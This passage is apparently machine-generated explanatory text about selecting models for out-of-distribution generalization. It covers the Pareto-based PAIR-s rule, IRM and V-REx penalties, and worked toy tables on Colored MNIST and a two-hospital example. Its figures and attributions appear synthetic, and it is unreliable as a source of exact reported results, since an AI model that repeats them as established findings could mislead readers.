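Chen and colleagues treat model selection as a problem with several objectives. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. Their selection rule, PAIR-s, accounts for the trade-off between the ordinary loss and the invariance objectives. They recommend using the loss, the IRM penalty and the V-REx penalty as the objectives.

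The two-bit problem shows why they add V-REx.

| Predictor | Mean training error | IRM penalty | V-REx penalty | Error in the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.311 | 0.000014 | 0.00012 | 0.607 |
| Extra solution, $v>0$ | 0.318 | 0 | 0.00027 | 0.765 |
| Invariant (shape only) | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 0.360 |
| Always zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When models are compared only on loss and the IRM penalty, the extra solution dominates the invariant predictor. Adding the V-REx penalty as a criterion returns the invariant predictor to the Pareto front. The zero model is not on the front, because the invariant predictor has the same penalties and a lower loss.

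The developer still has to choose among the three predictors on the Pareto front. If the score is the loss plus a weighted V-REx penalty, the invariant predictor has the best score only when the weight exceeds about 400, because the predictors' penalties differ so little. Chen and colleagues point out that a weighted sum is sensitive to its weights and cannot reach some parts of the front.

Because the loss is one of the objectives, a model cannot improve its score just by shrinking its outputs to zero. The objectives need to be measured on held-out images, because on training images a network that has memorized the labels dominates almost every other candidate.

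Chen and colleagues report that PAIR-s improved the test accuracy of the selected models by up to 10% on three DomainBed datasets.

### The five measures on the same small problems

All five measures can be computed by hand for the simple models in the earlier examples. The table assumes one feature per model, the best pooled scale and unlimited data. For the influence index, the table shows the variance before taking the logarithm. The IRM penalty, averaged over domains, equals the V-REx penalty here.

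| Value in the training domains | Colored MNIST, colour | Colored MNIST, shape | Two hospitals, scanner's mark | Two hospitals, genuine sign | Sum of the spurious Gaussian features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 85 | 75 | 85 | 85 | 98.3 |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Influence variance | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Feature variation | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |
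| Calibration error | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| IRM and V-REx penalties | 0.020 | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.078 | 0 |

On Colored MNIST, every measure correctly favours shape, but the accuracy term favours colour. In the two hospitals, one of which records diagnoses less carefully, every measure favours the scanner's mark over the genuine sign, and accuracy cannot correct the mistake because it is the same for both. The sum of the spurious features scores perfectly on every measure and has the highest accuracy, but it is right only 1.7% of the time in the test domain. All five measures compare how features relate to labels in the training domains, so replacing one with another doesn't help when those domains are too few or unevenly labelled.

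The rules differ more in how they use accuracy. Wald and colleagues use it as a filter, as do Ye and colleagues with the influence index. Among the models that pass, a small gain in invariance can outweigh any loss of accuracy that the filter allows. The variation score of Ye and colleagues trades accuracy against variation at a rate that depends on the pool. No rule relies on the invariance value alone, because a constant model would then be among the winners.

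All the results for the five measures come from the groups that proposed them. The two filter-then-rank rules from 2026 use other measures, although the one by Liu and colleagues is close to selection by calibration. Neither that rule nor Zaveri's clearly beat plain validation accuracy.
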